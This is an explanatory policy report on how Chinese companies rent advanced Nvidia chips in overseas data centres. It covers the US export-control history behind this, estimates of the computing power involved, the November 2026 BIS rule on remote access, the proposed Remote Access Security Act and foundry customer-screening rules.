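These letters were a weak basis for a global industry. Each answered a single enquirer, and BIS warned in the 2009 letter that different facts could lead to different obligations. The enquirer had described customers who stored data or ran set programs, which is very different from training a large AI model on thousands of chips. Even so, BIS kept this position for almost eighteen years. Before the November 2026 rule, US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves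 would have needed a licence, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

There were some exceptions:

- US persons needed a licence for any service, including computing, that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere.
- Treasury sanctions could separately forbid services to particular countries or people.
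- Some computers exported without an individual licence carried a ban on remote use by nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. BIS decided in 2009 that the ban did not apply to a cloud in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using.
- From May 2025, guidance from BIS covered the training of AI models for weapons or military intelligence.
- From January 2026, buyers of H200-class chips in China had to screen out unauthorised remote users, according to the licence conditions in the Federal Register.

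The May 2025 guidance came closest to covering AI training. BIS determined in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that access to advanced chips for training could enable military-intelligence and weapons uses in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists three situations in which a company might therefore need a licence. One is selling chips to a foreign data-centre company, if the seller has "knowledge" that a model trained on them will serve such a use.

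That condition left most commercial rentals unaffected. A Chinese company training a general-purpose chatbot might have no military customer at the time, and a cloud provider with no duty to ask about its customers would seldom find out if it did. BIS issued the guidance the same month it gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. Tom's Hardware describes that rule as treating overseas leasing to Chinese customers as an indirect violation of the export ban.

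Under the January 2026 conditions, a buyer of H200s in Shanghai had to screen its remote users, but a Malaysian company renting the more powerful B200 to customers in Shanghai generally did not. BIS could have attached similar conditions to licences for other foreign data centres. It had not historically done so, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. BIS could not attach licence conditions to sales that needed no licence.

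### Documented rentals

Most of what the public knows about particular rentals comes from newspapers, which often cite unnamed people. The largest plan with a published chip count involves ByteDance, which was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia, according to a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. The earliest case comes from a *New York Times* analysis of investment filings and trade records, according to *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026).

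| Date | Renter | Where | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (opened) | ByteDance | Malaysia, Bridge Data Centres | Not stated | Faisal |
| June 2025 (reported) | Four engineers' employer, unnamed | Malaysia | About 300 servers | Asia Times |
| November 2025 (reported) | INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Tan |
| December 2025 (agreed) | Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200 chips, $1.2 billion | Tan |
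| March 2026 (planned) | ByteDance | Malaysia, Aolani Cloud | About 36,000 B200 chips, over $2.5 billion | Reuters |

Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200. The January 2026 policy that made H200 sales in China possible did not cover Blackwell chips, so Tencent and ByteDance had no realistic prospect of buying the chips they were arranging to rent.

Press accounts can be vague about which chips are used. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that they were using the H20, which Nvidia had designed to be weak enough for sale in China. TechSpot's account mentions chips related to the much stronger H100 and to the older A100. Both accounts could be right, because a large company may rent several kinds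 of chip, but the difference in computing power is considerable.

The broadest evidence is the *New York Times* analysis, relayed by Faisal, which found that companies with some Chinese ownership or Chinese customers had built at least 29 of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. This is a count of buildings, so a site with one small Chinese customer has the same weight as one built entirely for ByteDance. Singapore's share is especially hard to judge. By last summer, sales billed to Singapore made up nearly a quarter of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, but a billing address does not show where the servers went.

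Demand rose again when Chinese companies began to expect tighter rules. On 12 November 2026, four days before BIS issued its rule, Reuters reported that Chinese companies were rushing to reserve Nvidia chips abroad (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, 2026). A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity, and smaller AI developers were considering approaching providers in Southeast Asia. The story relies on three unnamed sources and gives no chip counts.

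### Who can tell who the user is?

Rentals differ in how many people know who is using the chips. In an open rental, the provider signs a contract with the Chinese company itself. Tencent's Japanese deal, as Tan describes it, was an open rental. The customer's name should appear in the contract, invoices and account records, where an auditor with access to them can find it in an afternoon.

When a reseller holds the cloud account, the cloud provider may have only the reseller's name, so an auditor needs the reseller's records too. Shenzhen University, for example, spent about 200,000 yuan (roughly $28,000) to use A100 and H100 chips on Amazon's cloud through an intermediary called Yunda Technology, according to 3DTested's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. A customer could also go through several resellers in a row, some of them in China and under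 no obligation to answer American questions.

If an H100 cost $3.50 an hour, the $28,000 would rent one eight-chip server for about six weeks. That is enough for research on modest models but far too little to train a leading one. Reselling is therefore a bigger threat to efforts to keep out particular users, such as military laboratories, than to efforts to limit China's total computing power. For a very large training run, a renter would have to combine many such accounts or find a reseller big enough to attract attention.

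Large Chinese companies can instead have a data centre built for them. Bridge Data Centres opened its Malaysian site for ByteDance, and the Aolani plan appears similar. The customer's identity is hard to hide in these projects, because the builder, the lenders and often the chip seller need to know who will pay. Aolani had about $100 million worth of hardware when the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a project costing 25 times as much, so any seller would want to know who was funding the order.

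When a data centre has only one customer, though, it can be difficult to tell who controls it. According to AsiaOne, filings in Singapore show that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian business with ties to Megaspeed, received financing from Apex Enterprise Solutions, which belongs to Alibaba. Lending to a company does not make the lender its ultimate parent, so a Chinese customer could pay for most of a data centre and use all of it while the registered owner remained Malaysian. A licensing test based on headquarters might not apply in that case.

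Even if a provider knows who its customer is, it may not know what the customer is using the chips for. The enquirer whom BIS answered in 2009 had written that a cloud provider could not see what its customers were running. Tan writes that providers today have the technical means to monitor their customers' work, but generally say that they don't, partly to protect privacy.

### How much computing power do Chinese companies rent?

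Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, so a B200 counts as about 2.5. The measure leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

The most detailed estimate is in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It lists known projects, such as ByteDance's cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and gives each one a range of possible sizes. A multiplier accounts for undiscovered rentals. The estimate then uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from all these ranges and adds them up, to produce a spread of possible totals.

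*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates upper and lower limits for this amount. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services left 16 million. Excluding chips used by leading US AI developers left 11 million, and a closer look at the remaining buyers lowered the figure to 9 million. The lower limit comes from press reports of rentals.

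For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Estimate | What it covers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 1.03 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) |
| King, lower limit | Rentals known from public reports | 670,000 |
| King, upper limit | All chips available for commercial rent | About 9 million |
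| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Chinese companies would reach King's upper limit only by renting every available chip in the world, so it is not a realistic estimate of their use. King thinks the true number is probably around 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's range includes that figure, but the two estimates are not fully independent because both rely heavily on the same news stories.

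The three rentals above with published chip counts total 53,300 chips, or about 133,000 H100-equivalents. That is only an eighth of ChinaTalk's median estimate, and two thirds of that total comes from a ByteDance project that was still being planned in March 2026. The rest of ChinaTalk's estimate depends on projects of uncertain size, above all the Johor cluster, and on the multiplier for undiscovered rentals, which is a judgement.

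A second ChinaTalk article worked from demand instead, estimating how much computing power China would need to train and run its models. It reached the same total for all Chinese computing power, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the article's author acknowledges that the estimate involved a good deal of guesswork and that both totals could be wrong. The match also doesn't confirm what share comes from rentals.

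If ChinaTalk's figures are roughly right, rented chips provide more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies and over twice as much as smuggled ones (452,000 H100-equivalents in the same calculation). Some chips may be counted in both categories if, for instance, a Southeast Asian company bought them for a rental business and then sent them to China. Rented chips seem suitable for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk suggests that network delays between China and the data centres probably rule it out. Training needs fast connections between chips in the same building, but the engineers in China only have to send instructions and data. Alibaba and ByteDance are reportedly training models this way.

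ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would give a figure.

### Should the United States allow it?

The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress took up before the November 2026 rule, would give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote use of restricted technology, wherever the data centre is. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, AsiaOne reports.

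Supporters of the bill think it makes no sense to forbid the sale of a chip but allow the same buyer to use it remotely. Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. Tan points out that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need the physical chip, but rented chips are good enough for training advanced models and analysing intelligence.

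Opponents of restricting rental reply that it gives the customer less than a sale does. A provider can close an account in minutes, but nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. The provider also keeps records, and the rent goes to a company outside China.

Closing the account works well against a customer who needs the chips every day, but badly against one training a model, because that customer keeps whatever it has already copied. A company serving a chatbot to millions of people from a Malaysian data centre would lose its service at once. If the US government discovers a month after a training run that the customer was working for the military, the provider can prevent the next run but cannot take back the model. According to Reuters, ByteDance planned to use the Aolani chips for both purposes: research and development outside China, and serving its customers around the world.

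How useful cloud providers' records are to the US government depends on who holds them. US law lets the government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so Chinese use of those providers could give US intelligence agencies a view of Chinese AI development. But Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries for this reason. If so, the providers whose records are most useful to the US government have the fewest Chinese customers. A Malaysian provider may keep equally good records, but they help only if someone has the power to demand them.

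Renting out chips brings in substantial revenue, and Nvidia contends that wide access to American chips also keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Supporters of controls argue that the same access helps Chinese companies catch up with American AI developers and take their customers. Both effects are plausible. Nvidia gains from selling the chips, while American AI developers face competition from companies that trained their models on them.

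Tan also warns that if the United States cuts off rentals now, it cannot threaten to do so in a later crisis. China might also retaliate, as it did in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earths after the United States extended its controls to the subsidiaries of listed companies. However, easy rental weakens a bargaining tool that Washington already uses, because a Chinese company that can rent B200s in Johor has less reason to care whether BIS will license exports of H200s to China.

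Some analysts doubt that the problem is large enough to justify the trouble. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adapt an existing advanced model but were far too few to train a new one. That may be right about INF Tech, but ByteDance planned for more than fifteen times as many. Faisal reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026 that the new restrictions would limit the advanced computing power available to Chinese companies and slow their next models. Executives have some reason to blame outside events for slow progress, but the remark still suggests that rentals matter.

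The governments of the countries that host the chips also object, because controls would lose them business and extend American authority over data centres on their soil. Those data centres might switch to Chinese chips. Tan considers this a limited danger for now, because China has a severe shortage of AI chips to export, but the danger would grow if China made more of them.

A ban that covered only foreign rentals could also push Chinese companies towards data centres in the United States. BIS has little power there, because selling chips to an American company for use at home is not an export. US agencies would find it easier to see what the customers were doing, but the finished models would still leave the country. To prevent the training itself, the decision about whether to accept a customer has to come before the work starts. BIS now ensures this for large foreign data centres by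 requiring a licence, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

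## What does the November 2026 rule on remote access require?

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. This requirement is in section 744.24, a new part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The rule also requires a licence for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company is involved.

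The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the announcement by BIS (2026). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. BIS also skipped the usual public comment before issuing the rule, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Companies therefore had three days to read the 132-page text before it took effect. They can comment until 19 January 2027 but must comply in the meantime. BIS staff have to explain definitions that other departments drafted.

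### When section 744.24 applies

The Bureau of Industry and Security and the law firm Morrison Foerster describe four conditions. A supplier needs a licence if all of them hold:

1. It exports, reexports or transfers a covered item. These are the chips in the main control category, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. High-bandwidth memory sold on its own does not count.
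2. The item is going to a data centre, in any country, that will provide computing power directly or indirectly "to or for" a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5.
3. The computing power provided in this way exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, meaning the TPP of all the chips added together.
4. The supplier has "knowledge" of this at the time of the transaction.

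Here, "Chinese companies" is shorthand for the customers in the second condition, because China is by far the most important country in the group.

Whoever supplies the chips must get the licence, not the company that rents them. Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells 200 eight-chip H100 servers to a Malaysian operator, which has told the manufacturer that its main tenant will be a start-up in Shanghai. The manufacturer needs a licence. If the operator had lied convincingly about the tenant, the manufacturer might lack knowledge and so need no licence under this section.

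The manufacturer also cannot rely on the EAR's *de minimis* exemption, which can normally place a foreign-made product outside US jurisdiction if it contains only a small share of controlled US content. Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption is unavailable when anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use. The exemption would seldom have helped with a single AI server anyway, because the chips account for most of the cost. It might have mattered more for a large foreign-made system in which the American chips were one component among many.

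BIS will consider each licence application on its merits, which is more lenient than its policy on sales. If the Shanghai start-up tried to buy the same servers through a new Malaysian subsidiary, BIS would presume that it should refuse the licence. The difference fits the argument that a renter gets less than an owner, but it also gives Chinese companies a reason to keep renting.

### Why BIS controls the chips and not the rental

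The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers of items. Since 2009, BIS has held that cloud computing is a service and not an export, so requiring a licence for the service itself would have meant abandoning that position. Section 744.24 avoids this by regulating what people do with the chip. Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, concludes that the rule greatly narrows the old position but doesn't entirely overturn it. Some news summaries, including one by AIAIAI.FYI, incorrectly describe the rule as treating remote access as an export.

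An export control can apply to a chip that reached Malaysia two years ago because, under the EAR, a transfer within a foreign country includes a change in an item's end use or end user, even if nobody moves the item. Suppose a Malaysian operator has been using 1,000 H100s to serve local banks and now wants to rent them all to a company in Beijing. The operator needs a licence before it makes the change. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

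This approach makes the data centre operator partly responsible for enforcing US law, which is sensible because the operator knows far more about its tenants than Nvidia does. But it also stretches American authority, since the operator may be a Malaysian company in Malaysia, renting out its own equipment under a contract governed by Malaysian law.

Because the rule regulates the chip, it also leaves a gap within the United States. Section 744.24 does not apply to chips supplied to a data centre in Texas, even if every user is in Beijing. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

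### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. For B200s, at roughly 36,000 TPP each, it is about 330 chips. The rentals that newspapers had reported before the rule compare with it as follows:

| Rental | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University, on Amazon's cloud | 8 H100s (estimated from the price) | 127,000 | 0.01 |
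| Unnamed Chinese company, Malaysia | 300 servers (2,400 H100s, if eight in each) | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell chips (if B200s) | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

Every large project in the table far exceeds the threshold, but a university or military laboratory that rents a few servers through a reseller would fall below it. The older controls on military and weapons uses could still apply to those users, but only if the supplier knew about the use.

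What could a Chinese company do with a rental just below the threshold? At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 750,000 trillion operations per second, whichever chip provides it. Training runs achieve only part of that peak speed. Assuming 40%, which is a typical figure, 90 days of training would give:

7.5 × 10^17 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

Developers rarely publish this figure for their newest models, so the best comparisons are now two years old. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2024 that training its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. On 760 chips, that would take about five months. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from the same year, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would take 760 H100s four years. A company below the threshold could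 therefore repeat some of the best Chinese work of 2024, or adapt a newer model that somebody else had trained, but it could not train a leading model of late 2026. At $3.50 per chip-hour, renting 760 chips for the 90 days would cost less than $6 million.

The threshold applies to the capacity rented at any one time, not to total computing. A company that rents 700 H100s for two years gets nearly 17 times as much computing as one that rents 1,000 for a month, but only the second rental exceeds the threshold. A customer willing to wait could therefore do a lot of computing without its supplier needing a licence.

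The rule's summary refers to "companies" and its background section to "an entity", which leaves it unclear whether several customers at one site are counted together. If a data centre rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese start-ups, the total of 1,000 chips is over the threshold only if the start-ups are counted together. A cautious operator would assume that they are.

### The exception for recommender systems

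Section 744.24 does not cover commercial recommender systems because, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exception could matter a lot for ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommending videos. It could presumably rent thousands of B200s in Johor for TikTok's recommendations without the operator needing a licence under this section. If ByteDance then used some of them to train a chatbot, the operator would need a licence once the chatbot's share went over 12 million TPP, which is less than 1% of the planned Aolani cluster. But the operator would first have to notice the change, and it is hard to tell from outside what kind of work the chips are doing.

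### Existing rentals and the 90-day deadline

Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one after that will "face future export restrictions". Goods already in transit when the rule took effect have a shorter grace period, which ends on 21 December 2026 according to AIAIAI.FYI.

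The threat to cut off future supplies is unusual, because breaking an export rule normally leads to fines or prosecution. A likely reason for it is that an operator that continues an old contract has not changed how it uses its chips, so it is hard to identify a new transfer for BIS to punish. BIS can cut off future supplies without identifying one. The threat is serious for an operator that wants to expand or will need to replace its chips in a few years, but weak for one that already has all the chips it needs.

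Ninety days is also long enough to finish a substantial training run on a large cluster. If all of Tencent's 15,000 B200s ran at 40% of peak speed, they could perform about 10^26 operations before the deadline, nearly three times what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Tencent could then copy the model to China and let the rental end without anyone applying for a licence. A shorter deadline would have prevented some of this, but it would have been hard on operators that had signed lawful contracts and borrowed money to fulfil them.

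Applying may also be risky for operators, because an application has to describe what the data centre has been doing. Morrison Foerster says the rule includes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments for Chinese companies. If BIS believes that some past rentals were already illegal, an operator that asks for permission to continue may be giving BIS evidence against itself. The operator could reply that BIS had told companies for almost eighteen years that renting out computing power was outside the EAR, but that would be a better defence for the rental than for any false statement made when buying the chips.

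### Licences for five more countries

The rule's second main requirement is a licence for the five countries that BIS considers a diversion risk. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The requirement has no minimum quantity, so one server for a hospital in Bangkok can need a licence.

Trade statistics give some support to the choice of Malaysia and Indonesia. According to Nanos and colleagues, the value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China. Servers that travel through a third country can explain the gap, because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sends them. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. But the average price in the Indonesian and Malaysian data was between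 $350,000 and $450,000, which is far too high for an ordinary server and about right for one with eight of Nvidia's best chips. Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade was worth about $11 billion or more in 2026. This is decent evidence of large-scale diversion, although an average price cannot show which shipments were illegal.

Companies with headquarters in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter meets the reporting conditions. Stan describes the reports as monthly. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there would have to apply for one. The reports give BIS regular information about shipments to American companies, but that information comes from the companies themselves.

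The exclusion does not extend to section 744.24. For instance, Oracle could import chips into Malaysia under the exclusion, but its supplier would still need a licence if the supplier knew that the chips would provide ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP for general AI training.

The rule also makes it harder for foundries and packaging companies to show that a chip is below the control thresholds when its designer is in a country to which exports need a licence. BIS wants to prevent companies in certain countries from designing advanced chips and having them made elsewhere. Without this provision, a Chinese company that could no longer rent Nvidia's chips might have had more success ordering its own through a designer in a third country.

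### Ways round the rule

#### Splitting a rental

BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers" to stop a Chinese company from renting from several sites and staying below 12 million TPP at each. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them so that they work as one. An operator with three halls of 300 B200s on the same network would probably have to count all 900.

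Splitting chips across sites is impractical for the largest training runs. At 330 chips per site, Tencent would have needed about 45 separate sites for its 15,000 B200s, and ByteDance well over 100. The chips in a training run also have to exchange results constantly, so sites that worked together on one model would probably count as linked.

Running a finished model is much easier to divide among sites. A company can put a copy of its chatbot at each site and direct users to the nearest one. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move training to China and run models overseas. The design of the threshold seems to encourage this.

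The rule is less clear when the customer links the sites itself. A Chinese company might rent 300 B200s from each of three unrelated operators and join them with its own software. No operator would know about the other two, so none would have the knowledge needed to trigger the rule, even if the three sites legally counted as linked. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key subjects for industry comments.

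#### Hiding the customer

The rule covers resellers and front companies because it includes the words "indirect" and "to or for". If a Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s and passes all of them to a customer in Shenzhen, the rental is over the threshold. However, using a front company makes the supplier less likely to have knowledge of the customer in Shenzhen.

Ownership can be confusing even when nobody hides it. According to *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments to Four Southeast Asian Countries* (Faisal, 2026), a CBS News investigation found that Nvidia had sold advanced chips to at least two companies in the United States that Chinese firms control. One, RiCloud AI, is in San Jose, but its parent is headquartered in Shenzhen. The other, Aivres, used to be known as Inspur. Trade records show that Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia in just under two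 years, up to February 2026. The US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing.

A seller would probably be wrong to apply the five-country exclusion to RiCloud on the basis of its American address, because a separate, older requirement covers exports to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent. The harder cases are companies whose Chinese connection is a loan, a minority stake or a founder who has moved the headquarters to Singapore. BIS expects suppliers to look into indirect ownership and control, but the licence requirement depends on where the headquarters are.

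#### Using chips that BIS cannot reach

The rule keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, so it can apply to a chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes and ships straight to Malaysia. It does not apply to chips outside the control list, so Nvidia's weaker H20s would probably not count towards the 12 million TPP.

Some chips are within US jurisdiction, but the US would find it hard to enforce its rules on them. A data centre operator that bought smuggled servers is unlikely to apply for a licence to rent them out. An operator with no American staff, customers or bank accounts has little to fear from a US fine.

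For this reason BIS also puts pressure on governments, warning in the rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls. Singapore's trade and digital development ministries responded that they "do not condone" companies using links to Singapore to get round other countries' laws, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). They said they were also consulting affected companies about the rule's impact on business. Neither statement commits Singapore to inspecting data centres or sharing customer records with Washington.

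### What happened in the first weeks

BIS aimed the rule at Chinese rentals, but Nvidia's reaction went further. The company told server makers to stop shipping its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), a *Financial Times* report in The Straits Times. Dell and Super Micro then told buyers there that their orders would not arrive. The *Financial Times*' sources could not say whether the halt was temporary. The report did not mention Brazil, which has the same licence requirement.

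A blanket halt is understandable from a company under investigation, because Nvidia can lose far more from one shipment that ends up in China than from a few weeks of delayed sales in four countries. But the halt also affects buyers with no Chinese customers, who could expect BIS to approve their applications if they knew how to make them. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026) reports that one cloud executive told the *Financial Times* there was no guidance on how to apply.

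According to the same summary, banks also stopped about $500 million in loans to Aolani, the company that had planned ByteDance's Malaysian cluster, and more people have been offering Nvidia chips for resale since BIS announced the rule. Nanos and colleagues report that operators with Chinese tenants are among those trying to sell. These operators may find it difficult to sell, because the new requirement covers transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them. A Malaysian operator can therefore need a licence even to sell its chips to another Malaysian company.

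AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, about five times the value of the Aolani plan. The figure is early, and it counts a contract that waits two months for a licence the same as one that never goes ahead. Still, together with the halted shipments and loans, it suggests that the rule has already made large Chinese rentals much harder to arrange. A better test will come after 17 February, when it should be clearer how many operators applied for licences, how many ended their contracts and how many did neither.

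BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the existing ones, since Chinese companies outside China already needed a licence to receive the chips. Industry analysts are more divided. Shortly before the rule appeared, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, also for SemiAnalysis, that they strongly supported some restrictions but that badly designed ones would damage American interests. The halt in Southeast Asia supports their concern, because a Thai company that cannot get Nvidia chips, or find out how to apply for them, has a reason to consider other suppliers.

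### What would Congress add?

The version of the Remote Access Security Act that the House passed in January 2026 would let BIS require licences for remote access and punish companies that break the rules, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that a use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains, and BIS would then have to write regulations before any restriction took effect.

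The bill differs from section 744.24 in two important ways. *Remote Access Security Act* (Lawler, 2026), a June amendment that would have added the measure to a larger bill, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. This definition doesn't require the chip to have left the United States, so BIS could regulate a Chinese company's use of a data centre in Texas. It also includes "reckless, or negligent" access, so BIS might be able to act in some cases where a provider was careless about its customers, without having to show that the provider knew who they were or deliberately avoided finding out.

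The Senate version, by Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, is narrower. According to CongressDocket's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, it covers infrastructure services, in which the customer rents computing power and runs its own software, when the user is a government, company or person from China or another listed country. An ordinary online program that runs on a controlled chip would be less likely to need a licence. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, welcomes these limits as a way to avoid restricting low-risk software.

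The think tank also estimates that rented chips could increase the computing power available to China by at least 60% in 2026. ChinaTalk's figures imply an increase of about 58%, though the two estimates may well draw on the same press reports.

Supporters had been pressing for the bill long before BIS acted. ARI's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged Senate leaders in February to give it priority, and FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) described cloud access in June as a "dangerous loophole". The November rule makes a law less urgent, but their case for passing one is still as strong. BIS can withdraw a rule as quickly as it issued this one, and a data-centre operator might challenge in court whether renting out chips it already owns counts as a transfer. If Congress gave BIS clear authority, it could regulate the service directly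 without having to win that argument.

The AI Overwatch Act, a separate House bill, is mainly about chip sales. It would let Congress review and block licences to export advanced chips to China and other rival countries, much as it can with large arms sales. This would restrain an administration that wanted to approve more H200 exports. But most cloud customers never apply for an export licence, so Congress could not find out who is renting the chips by reviewing licences.

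## What must chip sellers and cloud providers find out about their customers?

Several of the most important controls apply only to a supplier who knows, or has good reason to suspect, what a customer will do with the chips, so it matters a great deal how thoroughly suppliers must check their customers. Foundries have detailed rules about whose assurances they may accept. Companies that sell chips and servers mostly follow guidance from BIS. Since November 2026, overseas data centres have had a broad duty to investigate their own customers. BIS proposed a similar duty for American cloud companies in 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final rule.

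### Foundries and packaging companies

A foundry usually makes chips that another company designed, so it may have only the designer's word for how powerful the finished product will be. Before 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mainly warned foundries that an order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needed a licence, whatever the customer claimed. BIS (2025) concluded that this was not enough, because some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors are above the control thresholds, and a customer could order a modest die and have a different company package it into something much more powerful. Contracts might also forbid foundries from checking the design file, and it is hard to judge a chip's performance from the file anyway.

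Chips made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC apparently reached Huawei through another customer after TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC die. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, another Chinese designer, whose chip matched the die. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

Under the January 2025 rule, a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is presumed to belong in the top control category. The easiest way to overcome this presumption is to have a designer that BIS has approved. BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Tesla, after considering factors such as their ownership and compliance history.

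BIS also accepted "authorised" designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly US allies, and no ultimate parent in China. Foundries must send BIS a quarterly report on these designers, listing the models and quantities they bought. Under the original rule, after 13 April 2026 a designer would have to apply for full approval and could keep its authorised status for only 180 days while it waited.

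For each authorised designer, the foundry's report includes a KYC form. The questions cover whether there is reason to doubt that the designer is a genuine business, whether it appears on US screening lists, and whether anything about the deal looks odd, such as a freight forwarder listed as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a "red flag", BIS's term for a sign of a possible violation, and the foundry must investigate it before going ahead.

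If BIS has neither approved nor authorised the designer, whether the foundry must treat a chip as controlled depends on the transistor count of the whole package. For example, if a foundry's process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion, which is below the basic limit of 30 billion. Two of these dies in one package count as 50 billion, so the foundry must treat the package as controlled. A foundry that never sees the finished package can't know which case applies. BIS therefore accepts a count only from a foundry that does the packaging itself or from a packaging company on an approved list, which originally had 24 names.

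These are probably the best customer checks in the supply chain, partly because only a few foundries can make advanced chips, so BIS has few companies to supervise. But the rule is only useful if BIS enforces it, and Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member has called for enforcement of a Biden-era rule on chipmakers' customer checks, probably this one.

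### Chip and server sellers

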